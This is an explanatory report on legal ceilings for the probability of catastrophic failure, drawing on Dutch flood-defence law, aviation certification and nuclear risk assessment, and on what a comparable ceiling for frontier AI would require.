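# Legal ceilings on the probability of catastrophic failure, and whether frontier AI could have one

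## What a legal ceiling on failure probability is

A legal ceiling on failure probability is a rule, in a law or binding regulation, that caps how likely a system may be to fail. Much safety law instead prescribes a wall thickness, an inspection schedule or a general duty to take care. A ceiling sets the required result and leaves the design to whoever runs the system.

Dutch flood law, for example, divides the country's main flood defences into segments and sets a maximum yearly probability of failure for each. For some segments the maximum is 1 in 1,000, which means the dike may flood the land behind it at most once in 1,000 years on average. The decree that contains these limits, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, defines failure as a segment losing its ability to hold back water, with the resulting flood causing deaths or substantial economic damage.

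An equivalent ceiling for AI would allow a model to cause a catastrophe at most once in 1,000 years on average, but it would lack most of the content of the dike standard. A dike segment has a start and an end on a map, whereas "the model" could mean one trained system, every running copy of it, or everything its developer sells. "Catastrophe" could mean fifty deaths or eight billion. Dutch engineers also base their estimates on roughly a century of measured water levels, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count.

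### Failure probability and its units

A failure probability is the chance that a system fails in a defined way per year, per hour of operation or per demand. The unit matters as much as the number, but people often overlook it when they compare risks.

If the dike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year, its chance of getting through a year without a flood is 0.999. Assuming the years are independent, its chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.999 to the power of 30, or about 0.970. So someone who lives behind the dike for 30 years faces about a 3 percent chance of a flood. Multiplying 30 by 1/1,000 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut only works when the result is small. Over 1,000 years, it gives 100 percent, while the correct figure is about 63 percent.

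A probability over a decade can also be converted to a yearly one. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the remark to object that no data support it. Spread evenly, 10 percent per decade is about 1 percent per year, which is ten times the yearly figure for the dike, for a worse event.

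In aviation, the ceiling is set per hour of flight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American figure of no more than one in a billion for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. At that rate, a single aircraft flying day and night would have such a failure about once in 114,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one about every eleven years.

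For equipment that mostly sits idle, the natural unit is the demand, meaning each occasion on which the equipment has to work. The Dutch amendment printed in Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerp van een algemene maatregel* (2025) sets a cap of 1 in 1,500 per closure on the chance that the storm surge barrier on the Hollandse IJssel, a river near Rotterdam, fails to close when it should. Multiplying a per-demand figure by the number of demands per year gives a yearly figure. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the example of a pressure-relief system on a gas flare. If demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the tolerable chance of failure per demand must fall tenfold, from 5 in 1,000 to 5 in 10,000, to keep the hazard to the surroundings the same.

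Someone drafting an AI ceiling would have to choose between a failure probability per request and one per year for the whole enterprise. A chatbot resembles a per-demand system because it answers requests. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means an average of one failure a day. A per-request figure would miss harm that a model does inside its developer's offices before release, so a yearly figure may fit better.

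### Where the number comes from

A legal ceiling on failure probability in practice caps an estimate, because no instrument can measure the probability that a dike will fail. It therefore matters a good deal who makes the estimate and by what method. Dutch flood engineers treat a probability of 1 in 1,000 as a measure of what they know, which combines the randomness of storms with their own ignorance of, say, the soil between two boreholes. The probability can therefore change even if the dike doesn't. Similarly, when a new dam holds back its first full reservoir, engineers lower their estimate of the probability that it will burst, although the dam is no stronger than the day before.

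For complex systems that almost never fail, the usual method is probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of failure from the chains of events that could lead to it and the likelihood of each event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts name the outcome to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree follows each starting event through the sequences that result as safety systems work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause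 it. The analysts multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for all the paths that end in the same outcome.

An invented example shows how the method works and where it can go wrong. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the two pumps that should then supply water each fail once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the core loses its cooling once in 10 million years (1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100). Now suppose both pumps draw on one power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The core then loses its cooling roughly once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. Analysts therefore pay special attention to faults that disable several components at once.

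The NRC explains that a full assessment gives a spread of values for each outcome, which no single number can replace. A law that sets a numerical ceiling therefore has to specify whether the average or some more cautious figure must stay below it. For AI, the difficulty starts with the assessment itself. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical method assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail, and they judge it a poor fit for large language models without significant adaptation.

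### Risk to one person and risk to many

A legal ceiling can limit the probability of the failure itself or the resulting danger to human life. One measure of that danger is individual risk, the yearly chance that the hazard kills a person at a given place. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calculates it as the yearly chance of the accident times the chance of dying in it. In a deep polder (low land ringed by dikes) where a flood would kill one resident in ten, a flood probability of 1 in 10,000 per year gives each resident an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch government's Delta Programme sets the same level of individual risk as the limit for everyone behind the dikes by 2050.

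Individual risk doesn't reflect how many people are exposed. TU Delft gives the example of a car whose technical faults cause a death with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, one person dies per century. With 10 million, 100 people die every year. The risk to each driver is the same in both cases, but a government would hardly treat the two alike.

Societal risk, the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a given number of people, brings in scale. Engineers plot it on a graph. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. A regulator can draw a limit line across the graph and require the curve to stay under it:

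F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. An accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2. The steeper line gives extra weight to the public's aversion to large disasters. The Dutch line for chemical plants and similar installations has α = 2 and C = 1/1,000.

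Imagine a plant with two possible accidents: a leak that would kill five people once in 100,000 years, and an explosion that would kill 200 once in a million years. At 200 deaths the Dutch line allows a frequency of only 1 in 40 million per year, so the plant fails the test. Under a line with the same height and α = 1, the allowance is 1 in 200,000 and the plant passes comfortably. The disagreement grows with the size of the disaster:

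| Deaths in one event | Allowed per year if α = 1 | Allowed per year if α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 billion |

Engineers drew the Dutch line for individual plants, and the bottom row applies it far beyond that purpose. Still, anyone who wants a limit line for AI has to choose how steep to make it, and at a million deaths that choice changes the limit by a factor of a million. The choice depends on how much worse people think one huge disaster is than many small ones, so engineering cannot settle it.

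### Ceilings and the rules that resemble them

Some numbers in safety rules are reference points rather than ceilings. Dutch authorities, for example, can approve a chemical plant whose risk is above the reference line if they give their reasons, and they must also justify the risk from a plant below it.

Under a ceiling in the strict sense, exceeding the number is itself unlawful. The Dutch decree classes its flood limits as obligations of result, which means that the dikes must comply from 1 January 2050 and that trying hard to comply is not enough. It allows some exceptions, including where compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A target is a number that designers or regulators aim for, but missing it is not in itself unlawful. The decree's air quality rules include something close to a target. For fine particles, a three-year average of 20 micrograms per cubic metre is an obligation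 of result, while a stricter average of 14.4 is only an obligation of effort.

A trigger is a number that prompts work while there is still time to do it. Dutch flood law pairs each ceiling with a stricter signal value for this purpose. The dikes around IJburg, a district of Amsterdam, have a ceiling of 1 in 100 per year and a signal value of 1 in 300. Once the estimated probability rises above 1 in 300, preparations to strengthen the dikes can begin. AI developers use a looser sort of trigger called a capability threshold, which marks a level of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues observe that these thresholds are based on ability as a stand-in for risk and do not include the likelihood of harm.

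Finally, a law can require safety without setting a number. British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Two factories can both comply and still have quite different failure probabilities if one is cheaper to make safe. A call for "a legal limit on AI risk" could refer to any of these arrangements, which would bind a developer in very different ways.

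### Three duties to revise

Risk estimates go out of date, and a law can then require someone to re-estimate the risk, upgrade the system, or reconsider the ceiling. People tend to use the word "update" for all three duties without distinguishing them.

The Dutch system contains all three. Dike managers must re-estimate the risk periodically. The second national assessment runs from 2023 to 2035, according to *Nieuwe Omgevingsregeling primaire waterkeringen* from Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency. If a dike falls short, its manager must upgrade it by 2050. In other industries, requiring an already approved installation to meet new safety requirements is called backfitting.

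Revising a ceiling is a political decision, and it can make the ceiling stricter or looser. The government tightened the limit for the Hollandse IJssel barrier from 1 in 200 per closure to 1 in 1,500 because a more reliable barrier cost far less than raising the dikes behind it. The minister made that decision in November 2022, and the amending decree in Staatsblad (2025) brought it into force on 1 January 2026. The same decree removed the ceiling for a dike at Kessel, in Limburg. Residents and local authorities had unanimously asked for this, the government expected no deaths from a flood there, and strengthening the dike would have cost more than the damage justified. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) addresses how to make such revisions less ad hoc.

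A law can impose one of these duties without the others. An operator that only has to re-estimate the risk could publish a higher estimate every year without changing how it operates.

### Frontier AI and the meaning of catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that only reads X-rays or only plays chess, the same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan experiments, and users find uses for it that its developer never planned. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, so a law on frontier AI covers a changing set of systems.

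Anyone setting a ceiling on the probability of "catastrophic failure" first has to define how severe such a failure is. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per year allows an average of one death every 20 years if the catastrophe kills 50 people, 1,000 deaths a year if it kills a million, and about 8 million deaths a year if it is human extinction. Extinction would also leave no later generation to learn from the mistake. Because everyone would die, there is no difference between individual and societal risk in that case. Each person on Earth would bear an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 per year, a hundred times the Dutch limit for people behind dikes.

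Descriptions of catastrophic AI risk are often loosely worded. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the phrase in the title and asks which outcomes would count as similarly bad. Developers' own documents can describe severity more concretely but still omit likelihood. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that describes severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and finds no probability attached to any specific risk.

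The definition also has to say what counts as a model failure. A dike has plainly failed if it lets a town flood, but a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may have done exactly what its user asked. A rule that covers only malfunctions would not apply to that case.

### Three legal approaches and three views on AI

Governments have put failure probabilities into law in three ways. Dutch flood law sets a maximum probability that dike managers have to meet and keep meeting. For aircraft, railways and rocket launches, the limit applies mainly before approval, when the applicant has to show that the design or launch meets it. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States use numbers chiefly to guide judgements that also rest on other grounds.

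AI law so far has no equivalent ceiling. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies in other high-risk industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable and make developers demonstrate safety, while AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now call on frontier developers to assess catastrophic or systemic risks, but according to Jackson and colleagues, these laws largely leave the method open.

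People disagree about what should come next. Some want a numerical ceiling on the probability of an AI catastrophe, like those for dikes and aircraft. Others prefer capability thresholds together with safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say what they will test for and how they will respond. A third group opposes any numerical ceiling, arguing that nobody can estimate the probability well enough for a law to depend on it.

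## A binding number: flood defences in the Netherlands

About nine million people live in parts of the Netherlands that could flood from the sea, the great rivers or the large lakes, and these areas produce roughly 70 percent of the country's gross domestic product, according to a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2023). Some 3,500 kilometres of dikes, dams, dunes and barriers keep the water out. Dutch governments have spent seventy years deciding how likely these defences may be to fail, writing those limits into law and checking whether the defences comply. Dutch flood law is therefore the fullest example of a binding number for the probability of failure, and the best case for studying what such a number can achieve.

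### From a water level to a flood probability

Before 1953, the Dutch raised their dikes to suit the highest water level recorded nearby. That year, a storm surge flooded about 2,000 square kilometres of land and killed 1,836 people. The government immediately set up the Delta Commission to prevent a repeat. According to *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a handbook by Dutch specialists in the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, the commission started instead from a probability. It proposed that sea defences in the west of the country should withstand a water level that the sea exceeds only once in 10,000 years on average. It chose this figure by weighing the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent, and it proposed less strict levels where a flood would do less harm. It also recommended closing several sea inlets, and work began after parliament passed the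 Delta Act in 1958.

The commission had looked only at the coast, but later bodies extended its approach to the rivers. The authorities evacuated 250,000 people there during high water in the 1990s because nobody could guarantee that the dikes would hold. The Flood Defences Act of 1996 gave each ring of dikes its own legal standard, and these standards eventually ranged from 1 in 250 to 1 in 10,000 per year.

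All of these figures concerned water levels, but a dike can fail well before the water reaches the top. Seepage can wash sand out from under it, or its inner slope can slide away. Engineers considered a dike's strength when they assessed it, but the legal number did not include it. In 1996 they were already considering a better measure, the probability of the flood itself, which became law twenty years later.

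From 1 January 2017, the Dutch Water Act set a maximum flood probability for each segment of dike, replacing the single water level that the old law had set for a whole dike ring. The preamble to the amending act, *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (Staatsblad, 2016), gives the aim of limiting individual risk to 1 in 100,000 per year. The probability of flooding was what people cared about, but it was much harder to calculate because it depends on the soil inside and beneath the dike as well as on the weather.

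On 1 January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act replaced this part of the Water Act, and the numbers moved from the annexes of a statute to the annex of a decree, where they are easier to change. In 2023 the minister estimated that an amendment to the Water Act normally takes about two years. For a decree, the government submits a draft to both houses of parliament, which can comment but do not have to pass it as a bill.

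### What the annex contains

Annex II of the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* is a table with one row for each dike segment. One column gives the ceiling and another gives the signal value. These rows come from the version in force at the start of 2024:

| Segment | Ceiling (per year) | Signal value (per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-1, Texel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3-1, Terschelling | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
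| 43-5, along the river Waal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 14-2, Rotterdam and Capelle | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30-4, Zeeland | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The values follow a scale on which each step is roughly three times as strict as the last. The signal value is usually one step stricter than the ceiling. On a few segments, such as the one on Terschelling, the two are equal, so the managers get no warning before the dike fails to meet the standard.

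A number like 1 in 1,000 is only enforceable if people agree on what counts as a flood. The law refers to deaths or substantial economic damage but does not define "substantial", because that depends on the place. In practice, engineers use a rule of thumb, described by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, that no flood has occurred if the water in a neighbourhood with a single four-digit postcode stays below 20 centimetres on average. The rule is based on experience that shallower water rarely kills people or causes large-scale damage.

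Some defences need a different definition of failure. The Afsluitdijk, a long dam that separates the IJsselmeer lake from the sea, could fail without immediately flooding anyone, because other dikes stand behind it. For such defences, failure means a loss of protection that substantially increases the load on the dikes behind. Movable storm surge barriers also have a limit per closure. The Diefdijk, an old inland dike, only holds back water if another dike upstream has already failed, so its ceiling of 1 in 10 applies per event.

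A long dike segment has more places where it could be weak, so it needs a sturdier profile than a short one to meet the same ceiling. Making the segments roughly equal in length reduces this distortion. A ceiling per segment still has a more basic limitation, which is that the chance of a flood somewhere in the country is higher than the chance for any single segment. It is difficult to work out how much higher, since one extreme storm can threaten many dikes at once. A ceiling per AI model would have the same limitation, and the total risk could grow as developers released more models, even if each one complied.

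### Deriving a ceiling from costs

The Dutch derived their ceilings in two ways and then applied a further test. The first method, from the Delta Commission, minimises the combined cost of building dikes and flood damage.

A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a government has to choose the height of one dike. Each extra metre costs k euros. Every additional β metres of height divides the yearly flood probability, P, by e (about 2.72). A flood causes D euros of damage. The government discounts future losses at a rate of r per year, so an expected loss of P × D in every future year has a present value of P × D / r. The total cost of a dike of height h is then:

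K(h) = k·h + P(h)·D / r, where P(h) = P₀·e^(−h/β)

P₀ is the flood probability at height zero. As the dike gets higher, the building cost rises and the expected damage falls. The total is lowest where a little more height costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens when k = P·D / (β·r). Rearranging this gives the best flood probability:

P = kβr / D

For example, with a building cost of 100 million euros per metre of height, a β of 0.35 metres, a discount rate of 3 percent and flood damage of 10 billion euros, the best flood probability is 0.000105 per year, or about 1 in 9,500. At that point, raising the dike by another centimetre costs 1 million euros and reduces the present value of the expected damage by the same amount. This height minimises the sum of the building cost and the present value of the expected damage.

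The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the damage doubles, the best probability halves to about 1 in 19,000. If the discount rate is 5.5 percent, the rate the Dutch used for the 2017 standards, the best probability rises to about 1 in 5,200, because future floods then count for less. The official analysis also valued each death at 6.7 million euros and added 12,500 euros for each person affected, to cover harms such as lost mementoes and the inconvenience of evacuation. If a flood in the example above killed 1,000 people, including those deaths at the official value would lower the best probability from 1 in 9,500 to about 1 in 16,000.

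Real dikes are more complicated than the formula because they sink, the sea rises, and the land behind them fills with people and property. The official calculation was therefore a search for the best series of reinforcements over time. Under such a plan, the flood probability drops sharply after each round of work and then rises slowly until the next. Where starting a project is expensive, the best plan is to build a lot at once and then wait, but sandy coasts are cheap to start work on, so managers do better to add a little sand often. The same calculation produced the signal value, which marks a point at which managers still have time to finish the work before the flood probability reaches its economic maximum.

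This method works for dikes because engineers know roughly how much protection another metre of height adds. AI has no established counterpart to β. Nobody has measured the factor by which another month of safety testing, for example, reduces the probability of a catastrophe, so a government could not fill in this formula for an AI model today.

### Deriving a ceiling from the risk to one person

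If costs alone decided the matter, the Dutch would protect cities well and villages badly, because a flooded village adds little to D. The second method prevents this by giving everyone behind the dikes the same minimum protection. It starts from the maximum individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year and works backwards:

maximum flood probability = (1 in 100,000) / (mortality × share of people not evacuated)

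Mortality here means the chance that someone who is still in the area dies in the flood. It is around 1 percent according to historical data, but can reach 10 percent in small, deep polders that fill quickly. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection illustrates how much the result varies:

| Mortality | Nobody evacuated | 90 percent evacuated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
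| 1 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

These are again illustrations. For the real ceilings, the analysts calculated mortality for each neighbourhood and based the dike's requirement on the most dangerous one. They used several scenarios, always including one in which the flood comes without warning, to estimate the share of people who would evacuate. That share is low in the crowded coastal areas, where many people would have to use the same roads.

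The stricter of the two results then became the basis for the ceiling. Individual risk gave the stricter result for about a third of the segments.

Neither method fully reflects the public's aversion to large disasters, so the further test concerned societal risk. The analysts drew a societal-risk curve for the whole country. With every dike at its new standard, a flood that kills 10,000 people or more would have a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per year. The curve stayed within reference values that allow more risk when people choose it freely, as climbers do, and less when they have no choice. Even so, the standards for six segments in the southwest, including those at Rotterdam and Dordrecht, take account of the especially large number of people who could die there.

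Some inputs to the calculation were political choices. Parliament had to choose the figure of 1 in 100,000, and somebody had to choose the monetary value of a life. The specialists themselves wrote that how safe is safe enough is a social and political question. The method confines the political choice to a few numbers that anyone can look up and dispute, so a village council that wants a higher dike can see which input it would have to challenge.

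### Duties, inspectors and money

Twenty-one regional water authorities manage most of the main flood defences. They have elected boards and levy their own taxes. Rijkswaterstaat manages the rest, including the big storm surge barriers. The law gives these managers duties with different timetables.

The first is ongoing. Managers have a duty of care, under which they inspect the dikes regularly, maintain them, and write and practise emergency plans. Continuous monitoring helps them track a dike's condition between formal assessments.

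At least once every twelve years, they must also re-estimate the risk and report to the minister whether each segment meets its standard. The report must include any flood probability that exceeds the signal value. The government evaluates the ceilings every twelve years. The 2016 act also set a twelve-year limit on the official rules for calculating a dike's strength and the load on it, after which the minister had to issue them anew, so outdated science could not stay in the rules indefinitely through neglect.

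The duty to upgrade is an obligation of result with a deadline of 1 January 2050, but it has exceptions besides the one for disproportionate cost. A water authority can get more time if the work is already in the national programme, if it cannot finish within a suitable period despite its efforts, or if circumstances outside its control change the outcome of the assessment. The obligation is therefore not absolute, since an authority that is running late despite its efforts can stay within the law.

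The managers assess their own dikes. The Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport (ILT), acting on behalf of the minister, checks whether they have followed the rules and, if they have, issues a declaration of conformity. Without this declaration, managers cannot get national funding to reinforce a dike that has failed its assessment, according to ILT's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023).

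Enforcement therefore depends largely on funding. Water authorities pay for everyday maintenance themselves. For reinforcement under the national flood protection programme, central government pays 50 percent, all the water authorities together pay 40 percent, and the authority that manages the dike pays the remaining 10 percent. Under the 2016 act, a segment generally had to exceed its signal value before its manager could get a subsidy. These rules give managers a reason to report a failed assessment, since it can qualify them for funding. The state also pays half the cost of any reinforcement needed because it tightened a standard. A private company that had to pay the whole cost of failing its own assessment would have much less reason to be candid.

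### The first results

The first full assessment under the new standards ended on 31 December 2022. Of the 237 segments, 38 percent met their standard. ILT sorted them into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share of segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ | Comfortably meets both signal value and ceiling | 3 percent |
| A | Meets both | 25 percent |
| B | Meets the ceiling but not the signal value | 10 percent |
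| C | Does not meet the ceiling | 36 percent |
| D | Falls far short of the ceiling | 26 percent |

The 62 percent failure rate is less alarming than it sounds. The standards are set for what the country will need in 2050, with more people, more property and a changed climate, and no segment had missed its deadline. Each segment also gets the score of its weakest part, so one faulty lock can make a long stretch of sound dike fail the assessment. All the storm surge barriers met their separate requirement for closing reliably.

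Some of the underlying estimates were also hard to believe. Engineers had calculated very high flood probabilities for some segments, including values as high as 1 per year, which would make a flood certain every year. Yet no main flood defence had breached for decades. A dike with a true flood probability of 1 in 10 per year would have only about a 4 percent chance of surviving 30 years, and several Dutch dikes were supposedly in that condition. *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1* (2024), by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection (ENW), examined ten of them.

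Much of the explanation was that the engineers began with cautious assumptions and refined them only until they were sure of a segment's category. A segment falls into category D if its flood probability is more than 30 times the ceiling, which means above 1 in 100 for a dike with a ceiling of 1 in 3,000. Further study might lower such a dike's estimate from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, but the dike would still be in category D, so there was little reason to pay for the study. The first estimate stayed in a public register that anyone could download but that did not explain how to read the figures.

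The calculation tools added to the problem. Some of the software contained safety margins that users did not know about or could not change. One program assumed an uncertainty of 10 percent in the length of the path along which water seeps under a dike, even where engineers knew the dike's width quite precisely. The models counted a dike as failed once part of the slope slid away, for instance, although the remaining earth might still hold back the water, and they left out emergency repairs. Many of the ten segments had passed the previous assessment on the same weaknesses that now produced huge failure probabilities. ENW concludes that the stricter standards cannot explain this, and that the cause must lie in the new tools or in how people used them.

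People in the field also disagreed about the purpose of the number. Some saw it as a way to rank dikes by urgency, for which a rough figure is good enough. Most of the network's members involved in the study wanted a realistic measure of risk, which others could use to plan evacuations or decide where to build. The first round served to rank dikes. ILT states that it reported categories because the available tools could not yet produce precise flood probabilities. So for the first six years of the legal ceiling, Dutch engineers could not precisely calculate the quantity it limited. This was workable because the categories showed where to begin and the deadline was still decades away. The second round, which runs until the mid-2030s, aims for credible probabilities.

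In the study, the network chose segments with estimated probabilities above 1 in 10 because decades of experience plainly contradicted those estimates. It notes that other estimates may be too low, which is much harder to detect. If the true probability for a dike is 1 in 300 and the calculation gives 1 in 3,000, thirty years without a failure will not reveal the error. An AI developer that reported a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000 would have the same problem.

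### Paying for 2050

The assessment also showed that more reinforcement was needed than planned. In 2014 officials had expected to reinforce about 1,500 kilometres by 2050, at a cost of 8.5 to 13.8 billion euros. After the first round, the managers estimated nearly 2,000 kilometres and about 24 billion euros. The consultants gave a 70 percent chance that the cost would fall between 15.7 and 32.9 billion. Under the existing agreements, the state and the water authorities would contribute about 12.6 billion euros by 2050, roughly half of the central estimate. In his 2023 letter, the minister acknowledged that the 2050 target was under pressure.

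By January 2026, 230 kilometres met the standard, out of 1,400 that the government then counted as needing reinforcement. This figure comes from Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), another letter to parliament. The programme had averaged about 23 kilometres per year over ten years. Finishing the other 1,170 by 2050 would require about 49 per year, slightly more than twice that rate. In the letter, the ministry concedes that costs are rising faster than inflation and that projects sometimes miss their milestones. It also announces new agreements between the state and the water authorities on planning, costs and risk-sharing, and maintains that the country can still meet the deadline.

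The programme is behind schedule, but without a number, nobody could have said how far behind, or which dikes should come first. The government published a figure showing that most of its own flood defences fell short, and then had to explain to parliament what it would do about it. A general duty to keep dikes safe would have made that shortfall much easier to overlook.

### Tightening one ceiling and relaxing others

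The Dutch have also changed the numbers, in both directions. The decree of September 2025 tightened the closing requirement for the Hollandse IJssel barrier to save money on dikes. According to the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 september 2025 tot wijziging van het Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2025), Rijkswaterstaat, which manages the barrier, asked for the stricter limit itself, in consultation with the water authority responsible for the dikes behind it. When the barrier closes more reliably, less water presses on those dikes, and they need less drastic reinforcement. This trade was possible because the requirements for the barrier and the dikes are both expressed as probabilities. Separate rules for the thickness of gates and the height of dikes would have made the two options harder to compare directly.

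Although the change was uncontroversial, it took effect more than three years after the minister decided on it. According to the explanatory note, the physical work for all the changes in the decree was already complete, which was a condition for making them. In this case, the law confirmed an improvement that the managers had already made.

The plans of January 2026 go the other way. The twelve-yearly evaluation of the standards had found no reason to change most of them, but it identified 36 segments where a change was worth considering. The minister now proposed to relax eleven ceilings:

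| Segments | Ceiling before | Planned ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schiermonnikoog (two segments) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Ameland (one) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Terschelling (first of two) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Terschelling (second of two) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Vlieland (one) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Texel (first of two) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Texel (second of two) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
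| Along the Waal (two) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Along the Hollandse IJssel (one) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Most of these segments are on the Wadden Islands, off the northern coast. The minister gives two main reasons. First, the 2017 standards rested on cautious assumptions about how many people could reach safety in time, particularly on the islands, and newer plans for each island show that there is enough shelter. Second, better simulations show that floods in some areas would kill fewer people than analysts had thought. The change for Schiermonnikoog happens to match the second row of the mortality table above, where the ceiling goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 if 90 percent of people reach safety instead of none. The row does not use the island's actual figures, but it shows how a new evacuation estimate alone can loosen a ceiling tenfold while each resident's risk of dying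 stays within 1 in 100,000 per year.

For the dike along the Hollandse IJssel, part of the reason is the barrier that the 2025 decree made more reliable. The minister would also like to relax the ceiling for a neighbouring segment, but only if the managers can guarantee an emergency procedure for closing the barrier if the normal procedure fails.

In many places the relaxation would have no immediate effect. Managers have recently reinforced the dikes on Vlieland and Ameland, for example, so a looser ceiling would only delay the next reinforcement. On Schiermonnikoog, however, most of a planned reinforcement project would no longer be necessary.

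According to the minister's letter, administrators in the north worried about how the national method would affect the islands and wanted a different standard there. The minister refused, arguing that the same method should apply to every region and that money spent on unnecessarily strict standards would not be available for dikes that urgently need work. He did promise that the state would help develop a broader safety strategy for the islands and would discuss how to achieve the other goals of the Schiermonnikoog project. The water authorities accepted the method but had wanted to be involved earlier, and they doubted they could explain it to residents. They also asked for investment in emergency planning, since a dike can fail whatever its standard.

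The islanders' concern is understandable. A government that is short of money has found technical grounds for requiring less protection, and residents cannot easily check a flood simulation. But the grounds are public, the limit on individual risk has not changed, and the same reasoning led to a stricter limit for the Hollandse IJssel barrier when that was the cheaper option. If a ceiling could only get stricter, the country would have to keep paying for protection that was required only because earlier estimates were wrong.

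The evaluation raised the question of whether some dikes in the Meuse valley should have a national ceiling at all. New calculations gave no reason to change the standard for at least 22 of the 46 segments there. For a large share of the others, the minister sees no realistic chance that a flood would kill anyone, and asks whether they still belong among the main flood defences. Because these segments are linked to other plans for the river, he has left them out of the proposed changes and intends to work out a separate arrangement with the local authorities.

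## A number to meet before approval: aircraft, railways and rocket launches

A Dutch water authority has to keep using a dike that fails its assessment while it plans the repairs, but a new aircraft can stay on the ground until it passes. Regulators can therefore make the manufacturer show that a design is safe enough before anyone flies in it. They can also order owners to correct dangerous defects found later. Safety then depends largely on the assumptions behind the approval, and on how quickly the regulator acts if they prove wrong.

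### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each "catastrophic failure condition" of an airliner. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of broken parts causes it. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

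British officials started from the accident record. Severe accidents were then happening about once per million flight hours, and the officials roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. They concluded that all the system faults in a new aircraft together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

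1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982 and has kept its values, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. But the limit for each failure condition still rests on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 of them. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at the limit, could have a catastrophic system failure once per million hours, as often as severe accidents of all kinds happened in the 1960s. The Dutch ceiling per dike segment also doesn't cap the total risk, which depends on the number of segments.

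### Words in the regulation, numbers in the guidance

Section 25.1309 of the US regulation requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which section 25.4 defines as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of that type. The figure of one in a billion is the FAA's recommended interpretation of that phrase. It appears in an advisory circular, not in the regulation, so it does not have the force of law, and applicants can ignore it if they show compliance in some other way.

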